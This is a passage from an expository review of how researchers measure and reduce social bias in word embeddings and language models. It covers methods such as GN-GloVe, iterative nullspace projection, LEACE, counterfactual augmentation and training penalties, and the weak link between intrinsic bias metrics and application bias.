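In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained new vectors instead of editing old ones. Their method, GN-GloVe, pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector. A developer can delete that coordinate, or keep it for a medical application in which a patient's sex matters.

GN-GloVe makes this quantity as small as possible:

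J = J_G + 0.8 × J_D + 0.8 × J_E

J_G is GloVe's usual error. J_D falls as words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition move apart in the last coordinate. J_E penalizes any gender that neutral words have in their other coordinates. It is the sum of (v · w)² over the neutral words, where w is a neutral word's vector without the last coordinate and v is the average difference between male words and their female counterparts in those same coordinates. The program recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data.

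The average gender projection of occupations was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was the best of the three at distinguishing definitions from stereotypes. In a test of which word pair best matched "he" and "she", with options such as "waiter–waitress" and "doctor–nurse", GN-GloVe selected the pair that differs by definition 97.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for ordinary GloVe and 84.1% for the hard-debiased version. On 40 questions with pairs that were not used to train GN-GloVe, the figures were 75% for GN-GloVe, 57.5% for ordinary GloVe and 25% for the hard-debiased version.

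### Stereotyped words stay together

Removing the gender direction changes how a word relates to "he" and "she", but has much less effect on how it relates to most other words. In this example, the first of three coordinates is gender:

| word | original vector | gender removed, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.768, 0.224) | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
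| mechanic | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

The cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" barely changes, from 0.97 to 0.96. The cosine between "nurse" and "mechanic" rises from −0.36 to 0, which still leaves them far apart. None of the words now leans towards "he" or "she". But if a program has learned from other data that "receptionist" goes with women, it can still infer the same about "nurse", because the two words are so close.

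Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens in real vectors. They tested the hard-debiased Google vectors and GN-GloVe, leaving out words that are male or female by definition. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she". They then used k-means, which groups vectors by how close together they are, to split these words' debiased vectors into two groups. They gave it no information about gender, but the groups matched the words' original leanings for 92.5% of the hard-debiased words.

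Next they took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender leanings, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which way a word leaned, and tested it on the other 4,000. Random guessing would have been right half the time. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated that count with the word's own original leaning.

| test | Google vectors, original | hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
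|---|---|---|---|---|
| words that k-means grouped by gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| new words classified correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Three WEATs that link male and female names to career, mathematics and science also remained statistically significant in both sets of debiased vectors.

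These tests use the words with the strongest stereotypes, so the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary words. Some of the grouping is also legitimate. For example, "chemist" should be near other science words regardless of who works in science. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to preserve such links, including those between fashion words. But if most fashion words lean female, keeping them together also keeps them recognisable as a female group.

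Gonen and Goldberg argue that this matters more in practice than the distance from "nurse" to "she". They imagine a résumé-screening program trained on biased past decisions. It could learn to rate some words typical of men's résumés higher, and then rate similar words higher too, without ever using "he" or "she".

Removing more directions does not solve the problem. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, applied principal component analysis to GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors and removed the components one at a time. Removing the first almost eliminated the gender projection of neutral words, which is close to true by definition because that component is essentially the gender direction. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed, while words lost more and more of their original neighbours.

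### Why race is harder than gender

English has dozens of word pairs that differ in little except gender, such as "he" and "she" or "uncle" and "aunt", but hardly any that differ only in race. "Black" and "white" are also colours. There are also more than two racial groups, so a single line from one group to another can't cover them all. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only briefly at race, using the line from "minorities" to "whites", and left the rest for later work. "Lawyer" and "parliamentarian" were near the "whites" end, and "butler" and "footballer" were near the "minorities" end.

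In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) replaced the pairs with larger sets of words. A set for religion could contain "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". They subtracted the average of each set from its members, pooled the results from all the sets and found the main directions among them. Hard or soft debiasing then works as it does for gender.

They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences written by American Reddit users, then measured the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between words for groups and words for stereotypes. A distance of 1 means no association on average.

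| | original | hard debiasing | soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

For race, the average cosine fell from 0.108 to 0.075 with hard debiasing and to 0.015 with soft debiasing. All the changes in the table are statistically significant. However, the measure averages over all the groups, so it does not show whether a stereotype is attached more strongly to one group than another. If "criminal" moved away from every racial group by the same amount, the score would improve but the differences between the groups would remain.

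Manzini and colleagues also found that words with similar stereotypes still clustered together after debiasing, though less so when they removed more directions. They warn that their word lists came from American studies and may not suit other countries.

Because word pairs are scarce, Dev and Phillips used first names instead. They averaged the vectors of the names in each group and used the difference between the two averages as the bias direction. For gender, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the one from word pairs, so names seem to be a reasonable substitute.

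For race, they used the African-American and European-American names from the 2017 WEAT study. They determined the direction from half of the names, tested on the other half, and averaged the results of three such splits.

| groups of names compared | effect size before | effect size after |
|---|---|---|
| European-American, African-American | 1.803 | 0.425 |
| European-American, Hispanic | 1.461 | 0.480 |
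| young, old | 0.915 | 0.704 |

This result is the most direct evidence that debiasing can weaken the association between names and pleasantness, and testing on separate names makes it more convincing. The words furthest along the African-American direction included slang terms for African Americans, and "drugs" and "illegal" were close to the Hispanic direction. The projection therefore removed some stereotypes along with the names' ethnic associations. But a direction based on names may also reflect age, social class and word frequency, so the result does not separate the effect of race from theirs. The WEAT also can't show whether stereotyped words still cluster together. In Robyn Speer's sentiment tool, using Numberbatch also narrowed the gaps between groups of names but did not close them.

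### Repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a program find the directions. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. If w is the classifier's list of weights, each vector x becomes:

x′ = x − (x · w) × w / |w|²

The program repeats this until a linear classifier can do no better than guessing. In the three-word example, after the gender coordinate is removed, a classifier with the weights (0, 1, −1) still gives "nurse" a score of 1, "receptionist" 0.68 and "mechanic" −1. Removing that direction as well changes "nurse" to (0, 0.5, 0.5), "receptionist" to (0, 0.62, 0.62) and "mechanic" to (0, 0.5, 0.5). The classifier no longer works, but "nurse" and "mechanic" now have the same vector. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, so it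 is much easier to keep the words distinct.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of removal on GloVe vectors, using words that originally leaned strongly male or female along the line from "he" to "she". A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of removing learned directions had already reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man" reduced it only to 80.7%.

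After the 35 rounds, the vectors also passed tests that vectors from the earlier methods had failed. The groups that k-means found no longer matched gender, and the three WEATs with male and female names were no longer significant. The vectors' correlation with human judgments of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

A small neural network, which unlike a linear classifier can respond to combinations of coordinates, could still recover the gender leaning of 85.0% of the words. Another nonlinear classifier, the type that Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier does not guarantee that others will fail. For professions, the correlation between a word's original leaning and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

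Many of the rounds may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only the direction between the average male and the average female vector. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed fewer of the words' neighbours. The 35 rounds still gave better WEAT scores, but most of their effects came after linear classifiers had stopped working. The researchers therefore doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias.

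### Exact linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can learn nothing about gender from a set of vectors if, and only if, the male and female groups have the same average vector. This is why a single projection can be enough to remove the information those classifiers use.

A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If two groups have the same average vector, they therefore get the same average score. Under any of the usual (convex) training penalties for errors, the classifier then does best by giving every word the same score.

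Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE finds the one that moves the vectors least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part of each vector that lies along the difference between the groups, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes only one direction.

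Belrose and colleagues removed the gender direction from vectors that the contextual model BERT had produced for short online biographies. Linear classifiers then predicted the person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In a similar test, Ravfogel and colleagues needed 300 rounds of projection, and accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

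LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the vectors used to calculate the projection, and it covers only linear classifiers. Suppose two female words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two male words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But a program that multiplies the two coordinates gets 1 for each female word and −1 for each male word, so it can always tell the groups apart.

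Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless its designers know in detail how the data arose. In principle, the vectors could contain gender in a form as hard to find as an encrypted message.

### The price of nonlinear erasure

Two years later, in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) still described the nonlinear problem as largely open. Two methods from 2026 have made progress in practice. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) removed an attribute gradually and tracked how much useful information was lost along the way. The loss was smaller for more capable language models, whose vectors keep different kinds of information more separate.

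Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to turn each vector x into a new vector z, and another to rebuild x from z and the person's gender, c. The second network receives the gender separately, so z does not need to contain it. Training makes this as small as possible:

|x − rebuilt x|² + λ × (statistical dependence between z and c)

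The first term keeps everything else about the text in z, and the second removes gender. The table shows how well classifiers trained afterwards could predict gender and profession from vectors of the biographies. Guessing gets gender right about 56% of the time. The last column shows results for two versions of Obliviator at similar levels of gender accuracy.

| language model | gender accuracy | profession accuracy | profession accuracy, Obliviator |
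|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and z is fully independent of gender, no classifier can recover gender from z, and z keeps everything else. Real training only approximates these conditions. The proof also assumes that the rest of the text is unrelated to gender, which is not true of biographies, since some professions have far more women than others. In simulations, small departures from this assumption did only a little harm. The method also did well at removing race from tweets, although the race labels came from the writers' dialect rather than from the writers themselves.

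When gender and profession are related, even linear erasure runs into a conflict that no better method can avoid. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of women and men, all of them nurses or surgeons. Of the women, 80% are nurses, and of the men, 20%. We want female and male nurses to have the same average vector, a, and female and male surgeons to have the same average vector, b. The overall averages are then:

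- women: 0.8a + 0.2b
- men: 0.2a + 0.8b
- difference: 0.6 × (a − b)

Hiding gender across the whole collection requires the difference to be zero, so a must equal b. But then a linear classifier can't tell nurses from surgeons. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* for any two related characteristics. So if erasure hides gender overall but leaves the professions distinguishable, gender remains detectable among the nurses or among the surgeons.

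He and colleagues found the same pattern in image models. In photographs of faces, attributes that LEACE had hidden overall were still detectable within categories in all four models they tested. They designed a version that equalises the averages within each category instead. On chest X-rays, within each diagnosis, it hid whether the patient had a chest tube about as well as LEACE did, and it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost in detecting a collapsed lung.

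With that version, the vectors would still distinguish nurses from surgeons but would hide gender within each profession. Anyone who guessed that a nurse in the collection was a woman would still be right 80% of the time, and no change to the vectors can prevent that as long as they show who is a nurse.

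## Do fairer vectors make fairer applications?

Researchers judged most of these debiasing methods by intrinsic measures, such as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which are calculated from the vectors alone. Extrinsic measures assess an application built on the vectors, for example by how much a sentiment score changes when the name in a sentence is changed. Debiasing researchers assumed that improving scores on intrinsic measures would also improve them on extrinsic ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had confirmed this when they wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020).

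### How a tool can keep a stereotype that its vectors have lost

In a simple example, word vectors have two coordinates, the first for pleasantness. Pleasant words lie at (0.8, 0) and unpleasant ones at (−0.8, 0). After debiasing, name A is at (0, 0.3) and name B is at (0, −0.3). Each name is as close to the pleasant words as to the unpleasant ones, so the WEAT measures no difference between the names.

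A developer then trains a sentiment classifier on restaurant reviews. If words with a negative second coordinate, such as the names of certain dishes or neighbourhoods, appear more often in reviews with few stars, the classifier might learn the weights (2, 1). Name A would score 0.3 and name B would score −0.3. The difference comes from the reviews, and cleaning the first coordinate could not have prevented it.

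Some developers also let training adjust the vectors, which can bring back an association that debiasing removed. But if names don't help predict the ratings, training may give little weight to the differences between their vectors, and a stereotype in the vectors will then have little effect on the scores.

### Testing the link in hundreds of systems

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured how closely bias in word vectors correlates with bias in the applications built on them. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and calculated their WEAT scores. They then built an application on each set of vectors and measured how much better it worked for one group than for another. They made the vectors more or less biased and repeated the process until they had hundreds of trained systems to compare.

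To change the bias, they either removed some stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences, up to 5% of the training text, or adjusted the finished vectors to move pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. They avoided projection methods because these leave stereotyped words clustered, so it would have been unsurprising if they did not change the application's bias.

One application was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a biased system may link "she" to the nurse. The other application was hate speech detection in English and Spanish. For each system, the researchers compared groups on precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds).

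No correlation held across all the conditions. The clearest correlation was in coreference with word2vec, where lower WEAT scores went with moderately smaller gaps. With fastText, the same task showed no significant relationship. In English hate speech detection, as WEAT scores fell, gaps in recall shrank when the researchers edited finished vectors but grew when they edited the training text. In Spanish, no condition showed a positive correlation for gender bias.

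The choice of embedding method could even reverse a gap. Before any debiasing, the fastText system's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while the word2vec system's precision was 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men.

### What changes when the word lists match

The WEAT lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used concern careers, mathematics, science and the arts, while the coreference test concerns jobs such as "physician" and "secretary", so a weak correlation might only mean that the two measures covered different stereotypes. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the application's own data. They used the jobs in the test sentences for coreference, and for hate speech they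 used pointwise mutual information to find words typical of hateful tweets and of each group.

They made 45 sets of vectors with different levels of bias. The table gives the range of correlations between the WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1 (which combines the first two), for word2vec and fastText together.

| application and gap | original WEAT lists | matched lists |
|---|---|---|
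| coreference, stereotyped against counter-stereotyped sentences | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| hate speech, aimed at men against aimed at women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| hate speech, tweets in White against African-American English | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

For coreference, matching the lists changed the result from no correlation to a very strong one, so the title of the earlier paper is too sweeping. But the matching also changed the intervention. In these experiments, Katô and Miyao raised and lowered the bias using the job words that appeared in the test, plus similar words. Moving "physician" away from "he" changed how a system handled sentences about physicians. That is useful to know, but it does not make a general WEAT score a good predictor.

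The matching had little effect on hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful, so the system has to use more than the similarity between a few words. The last row includes the three WEATs with European-American and African-American names. Their scores barely predicted how the detector treated tweets in African-American English, though the tests used names rather than dialect.

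Even for coreference, a gap of about 0.1 in F1 remained when the WEAT score was 0, so a developer who judged the vectors by their WEAT score alone would have missed it.

Results for language models also depend on the data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application when both were calculated on the same dataset. When the researchers calculated the intrinsic measure on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² of 0.025).

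### Bias after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained language model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether fixing the pretrained model first makes the final classifier fairer. They used RoBERTa, a contextual model similar to BERT, to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to decide whether the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used were toxic or harmless.

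For the biographies, the researchers removed the gender direction from the model's vectors before fine-tuning. This reduced the model's tendency to link jobs with "he" or "she", but the final classifier behaved almost as before. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". When they applied the correction at 50 times its normal strength, the gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the gaps without correction.

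The fine-tuning data explained much more than the pretrained model's bias did. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's success rate for women relative to men. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by the amount achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

Balancing the fine-tuning data did not work either. Giving each occupation equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies left the pattern of gaps almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.94). Pronoun counts had predicted the bias but were not its whole cause, because the sentences around the pronouns still differed.

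The problem persists in the toxicity classifier because the model can learn the same stereotype from either its pretraining text or the comments used to fine-tune it. When Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of the identity terms from the comments, the fine-tuned model still classed the single word "gay" as toxic. They think it had learned this from the web text used in pretraining. Deleting the terms worked only for a model with no pretraining, but such models classified only 67.4% of comments correctly, compared with 94.3% for pretrained models.

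A different kind of early correction may last longer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tunes a model on a task with a penalty for biased behaviour, then replaces its final layer and fine-tunes it on a new task without the penalty. The researchers report that this reduced bias in the new task, in experiments on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference. Steed and colleagues see this as consistent with their own results, because in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrites what the model learned before.

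Many developers now give a language model written instructions instead of fine-tuning it. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for the pretrained model and the task, and found that biases can carry over from one to the other. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), in its review of earlier work, also describes stronger links between the two for prompted models than for fine-tuned ones. A likely reason is that instructions don't change the model's weights, so no later training overrides what it learned first. Steed and colleagues' findings may therefore not apply when someone simply asks a chatbot to rate a text.

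### Three ways to change a toxicity classifier

If the application is what matters, developers can work on it directly. Garg and colleagues, who had found classifiers that gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" very different scores, compared three ways of doing so. They trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and used 35 identity terms:

- augmentation, which adds copies of the comments with one identity term swapped for another and keeps the original label
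- blindness, which replaces every identity term with the same placeholder
- a penalty during training whenever a comment and its swapped version get different scores

They then took short, harmless comments from another forum, swapped the identity terms, and calculated the average change in the toxicity score. They also tried 15 terms that had not been used in the training.

| method | average change, training terms | average change, new terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
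|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| strong penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Overall accuracy was nearly the same for every method, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. None of the methods helped much with terms that weren't on the list, so whoever writes the list largely decides who benefits.

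### Swapping names and identity terms

Augmentation had the smallest effect in this comparison, and it increased the average change from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless sentences made from templates. Augmentation only gives the classifier more examples, without forcing it to score the two versions alike.

Some swaps also train the model on wrong labels. "That's so gay" is an insult but "That's so straight" is not, so a toxic label copied from the first sentence to the second would be wrong. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. Other swaps produce nonsense because a word has several meanings, as when a program turns "a black car" into "an Asian car". Changing one word may also not be enough, since "Christians go to church" needs two changes to become a sensible sentence about Jews.

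First names need particular care because they have to agree with the pronouns around them. An early version of augmentation by Lu and colleagues did not swap pronouns that referred to a named person, so that "Elizabeth" would not be called "he". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that this can strengthen a stereotype. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and calls him "he", the pronoun stays the same in the copy, and the link between "he" and "executive" now appears twice.

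To address this, Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped the names in the text used to train word vectors. They took the 2,500 most common male and 2,500 most common female names in American Social Security records and paired names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one sex. If a program swapped "James" with a rare name such as "Sybil", the rare name would appear wherever "James" had and become a new marker of maleness. A second program checked whether words such as "Rose" and "Mark" were names in each sentence. They then swapped the names and gendered words in a random half of the documents, which avoids duplicating the text.

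In tests on news text and Wikipedia, the method reduced the average effect size on the WEATs for mathematics, science and careers from 1.60 to 0.95. It also reduced gender clustering among words that had leaned strongly male or female, by 58% for news and 39% for Wikipedia. The correlation with human judgments of word similarity fell only slightly for news, from 0.385 to 0.380, and a classifier of film reviews worked at least as well with the new vectors as with the original ones.

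However, another classifier could still recover the original gender leaning of 88.9% of the words from the Wikipedia vectors. The film-review test measured its classifier's accuracy but not whether it treated men and women alike, so the experiment does not show how much name swapping helps an application.

Several failures come from the list of pairs. "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", and words such as "uterus" have no counterpart. Pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as male, although most people now use it for anyone. The method also assumes two genders. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest applying it to race, but expect suitable pairs of names to be hard to find.

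Newer methods use language models to write the swapped sentences or choose ones that fit the context. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) tests such a method on five models, including Llama 3.2 1B. For BERT and GPT-2, the researchers measure bias in the model and in applications after every pass through the data, so readers can see whether the two decrease together.

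### Penalising different scores

The penalty that Garg and colleagues used makes equal treatment part of what the classifier is trained to achieve. Training makes this total as small as possible:

Σ (usual error) + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x is a comment, x′ is the same comment with a different identity term, and g is the score before the program converts it to a probability. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A probability of 98% corresponds to a score of 3.9 and one of 2% to −3.9, so the original classifier's scores for "gay" and "straight" were 7.8 apart.

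A strong penalty also changed the vectors, although nobody edited them directly. The classifier learned to treat identity terms as near-synonyms, with an average cosine similarity of 0.87 between them, compared with 0.25 in the ordinary classifier.

That causes errors with asymmetric pairs. Among comments with identity terms, the penalised classifier missed 83 toxic ones that the ordinary classifier had caught, and correctly classified 20 comments that the ordinary one had got wrong. At least 27 of the 83 were toxic because of the particular group they mentioned. The researchers also applied the penalty only to harmless comments, but the identity terms' vectors still moved closer together, and the classifier ignored the terms in toxic comments as well.

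Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, applied a similar penalty to language models that write text. They wanted a model to continue "My friend is a baker, and we" in as positive a tone as it would for an accountant. Their method has three steps:

- train a language model to predict the next word in the usual way
- train a small classifier to estimate sentiment from the model's internal vectors
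- continue training the model on text with names, countries or occupations, and add a penalty if swapping one of these words changes the classifier's internal response

The total error in the last step is the usual prediction error plus λ × (1 − the cosine similarity of the two responses). A simpler version skips the classifier and compares the model's vectors directly.

Huang and colleagues measured bias by having a model write many continuations for each word and scoring their sentiment from 0 to 1. For every possible cut-off, they compared the share of each word's texts that scored above it, then averaged the differences. If all the texts about bakers scored 0.7 and all those about accountants scored 0.5, cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.7 would have all the baker texts above them and none of the accountant texts. The shares would be equal at all other cut-offs, so the average difference would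 be 0.2.

When people rated the texts, the gap between "designer" and "accountant" fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and the gap between "Libya" and "Iceland" from 0.291 to 0.155. These figures come from only 50 sentences per word. Automatic scores showed the same trend for first names, but the researchers grouped the names by sex, so there is no separate result for African-American names.

The labels for the second step came from Google's Cloud sentiment tool, which had scored "I'm gay" as negative. Huang and colleagues knew such a tool could be biased, so they also checked their results with a BERT classifier and a simple count of positive and negative words, which is unaffected by names.

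The models predicted ordinary text about as well as before, but a strong penalty made them ignore the word in question. The table shows this for the model trained on news.

| strength of the penalty (λ) | continuations that mention the name |
|---|---|
| no penalty | 28.0% |
| 10 | 28.1% |
| 100 | 24.8% |
| 1,000 | 13.5% |

The simpler version did more damage. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the share fell from 53.5% to 0.2% at a λ of 100. At a λ of 1,000, a model trained on news produced almost the same irrelevant text for a prompt about a new sheriff as for one about a new designer. A model whose output doesn't depend on the prompt treats every group the same, so bias scores should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

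### Hiding names

Replacing names or identity terms with a placeholder guarantees that swapping one term for another won't change the score, but the score can still be unfair. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, this method, called blindness, gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same toxicity score of 0.61. The model had come to associate the placeholder with toxicity because of the terms it replaced, so sentences about straight people now scored as toxic too.

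Other words can reveal the same information as a name. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the gaps between women and men narrowed but did not close. The classifiers still tended to do better for women in occupations with more women, though the correlation fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74, depending on the type of classifier.

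De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that gaps of this kind make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose 100 of 500 surgeons are women, and a recruiter's program recognises 60% of the women and 78% of the men as surgeons. It finds 60 women and 312 men, so women make up 20% of the surgeons but only 16% of those it finds.

Hiding names during training can also fail. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) warns that a model trained on anonymised text will still encounter names when it is used on real text.

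Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found a way to use names without showing them to the classifier. The classifier reads only the rest of a person's record. During training, a separate calculation looks up the fastText vectors for the person's first and last names and averages them. For each occupation, it then computes:

average of (p − average p) × (n − average n)

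Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the person's true occupation, and n is the vector for the name. If people whose names lie in one part of the space tend to get higher probabilities, the result is far from zero, and training adds a penalty. Nobody has to record anyone's race or sex, which employers may not be allowed to use. The classifier needs names only during training.

Romanov and colleagues tested this on a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in correct predictions fell from 0.299 to 0.163, and the gap between White and non-White people fell from 0.120 to 0.080. The average rate of correct predictions for the two income classes fell from 79.5% to 79.0%. The dataset had no names, so the researchers gave each person an invented first name typical of their race and sex, which probably made the task easier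 than it would be with real names. On real biographies, the method also reduced both gaps with almost no loss of accuracy.

The method depends on the name vectors containing information about race and sex, so the penalty would not have worked if someone had thoroughly removed that information first.

### Rules for behaviour or cleaner vectors?

Caliskan and colleagues (2017) recommend stating explicitly what behaviour is acceptable, instead of relying on unbiased representations. People absorb stereotypes too, but can still follow a rule against acting on them. In a program, the rule could be a mathematical condition on its decisions, or a separate component that checks the learned part's output.

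The penalties on swapped pairs are rules of this kind, and they changed behaviour more reliably than editing vectors did. A rule is also easier to inspect, because anyone can test whether swapping a name changes a score. But someone has to decide which differences are wrong, and "That's so gay" shows that treating the names of all groups alike is not always right.

They also have to choose how to measure compliance. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) examined a program that ranks job applicants, using nine variants designed to reveal bias. All nine passed the checks an auditor would most naturally try first, such as how many applicants stayed in the top ten. Measures of changes in the ranking's order and quality showed some differences. One warning about quality also applied to the ranking before any test for bias, so it indicated a generally weak ranking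 rather than discrimination.

There is still a case for improving the vectors. A rule protects only the application it was written for. Thousands of developers may download the same vectors, and many will never write such a rule. Some programs, such as search tools that return the nearest words, use the similarities between vectors directly, with no later training stage that could correct them. The coreference results also show that changing the vectors can help when an application depends closely on the changed associations.

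The toxicity experiments by Steed and colleagues give a more specific reason to combine cleaner vectors with a later correction. Deleting identity terms from the labelled comments worked only when the model had no associations from pretraining. Discarding all pretraining is impractical, but weakening only the harmful associations might allow the later correction to work. None of these experiments tested this on first names by comparing the same sentiment tool with cleaned vectors, with a penalty for name swaps, and with both.

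## Do models trained to avoid prejudice still make the same associations?

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs one vector for each word. GloVe supplies that, but a contextual model such as BERT computes a new vector for "Jamel" in every sentence. Researchers therefore have to choose a sentence to put the word in, and their choice can change the result.

Chatbots are harder still to test, because companies usually keep their models' vectors private and train the models further after they have learned from web text. This alignment training often uses people's ratings of a model's answers, and one of its aims is to stop openly prejudiced output. Researchers have therefore turned from vectors to the probabilities models assign to words, and then to the text and decisions that models produce.

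### Putting the names into sentences

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), May, Wang and colleagues tried the simplest adaptation of the WEAT. They put its words into short sentences that add little meaning, such as "This is Katie", "Jamel is here" and "This is evil". They then calculated the effect size as usual, using the vector a model gives each sentence. The table shows their results for European-American and African-American names with pleasant and unpleasant words.

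| model | single words | sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the sentence | 1.41 | 0.52 |
| InferSent | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| GenSen | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| GPT | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| BERT | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| ELMo | −0.40 | −0.38 |

The sentence results for GPT, BERT and ELMo, the most advanced of the seven models, are not statistically significant, but this does not establish that they had lost the association. They had learned from ordinary text, and nobody had trained them to avoid bias. The sentences themselves can also lower the score. In the GloVe row, the stored vectors for the names are the same in both columns, so the fall from 1.41 to 0.52 comes entirely from the added words.

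Other results were inconsistent in ways that cast doubt on the test. Linking men with mathematics and women with the arts is almost the same stereotype as linking men with science and women with the arts, but in BERT the sentence test gave a p-value of 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. In ELMo, the evidence for the association with names grew stronger as the word lists got shorter, although shorter lists should have weakened it.

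May and colleagues suspected that cosine similarity does not suit these models. Ono and colleagues later found support for this in GPT-2, where even random pairs of vectors have a cosine close to 1. The sentence test can provide evidence of an association, but not of its absence.

### Asking a model to fill in the blank

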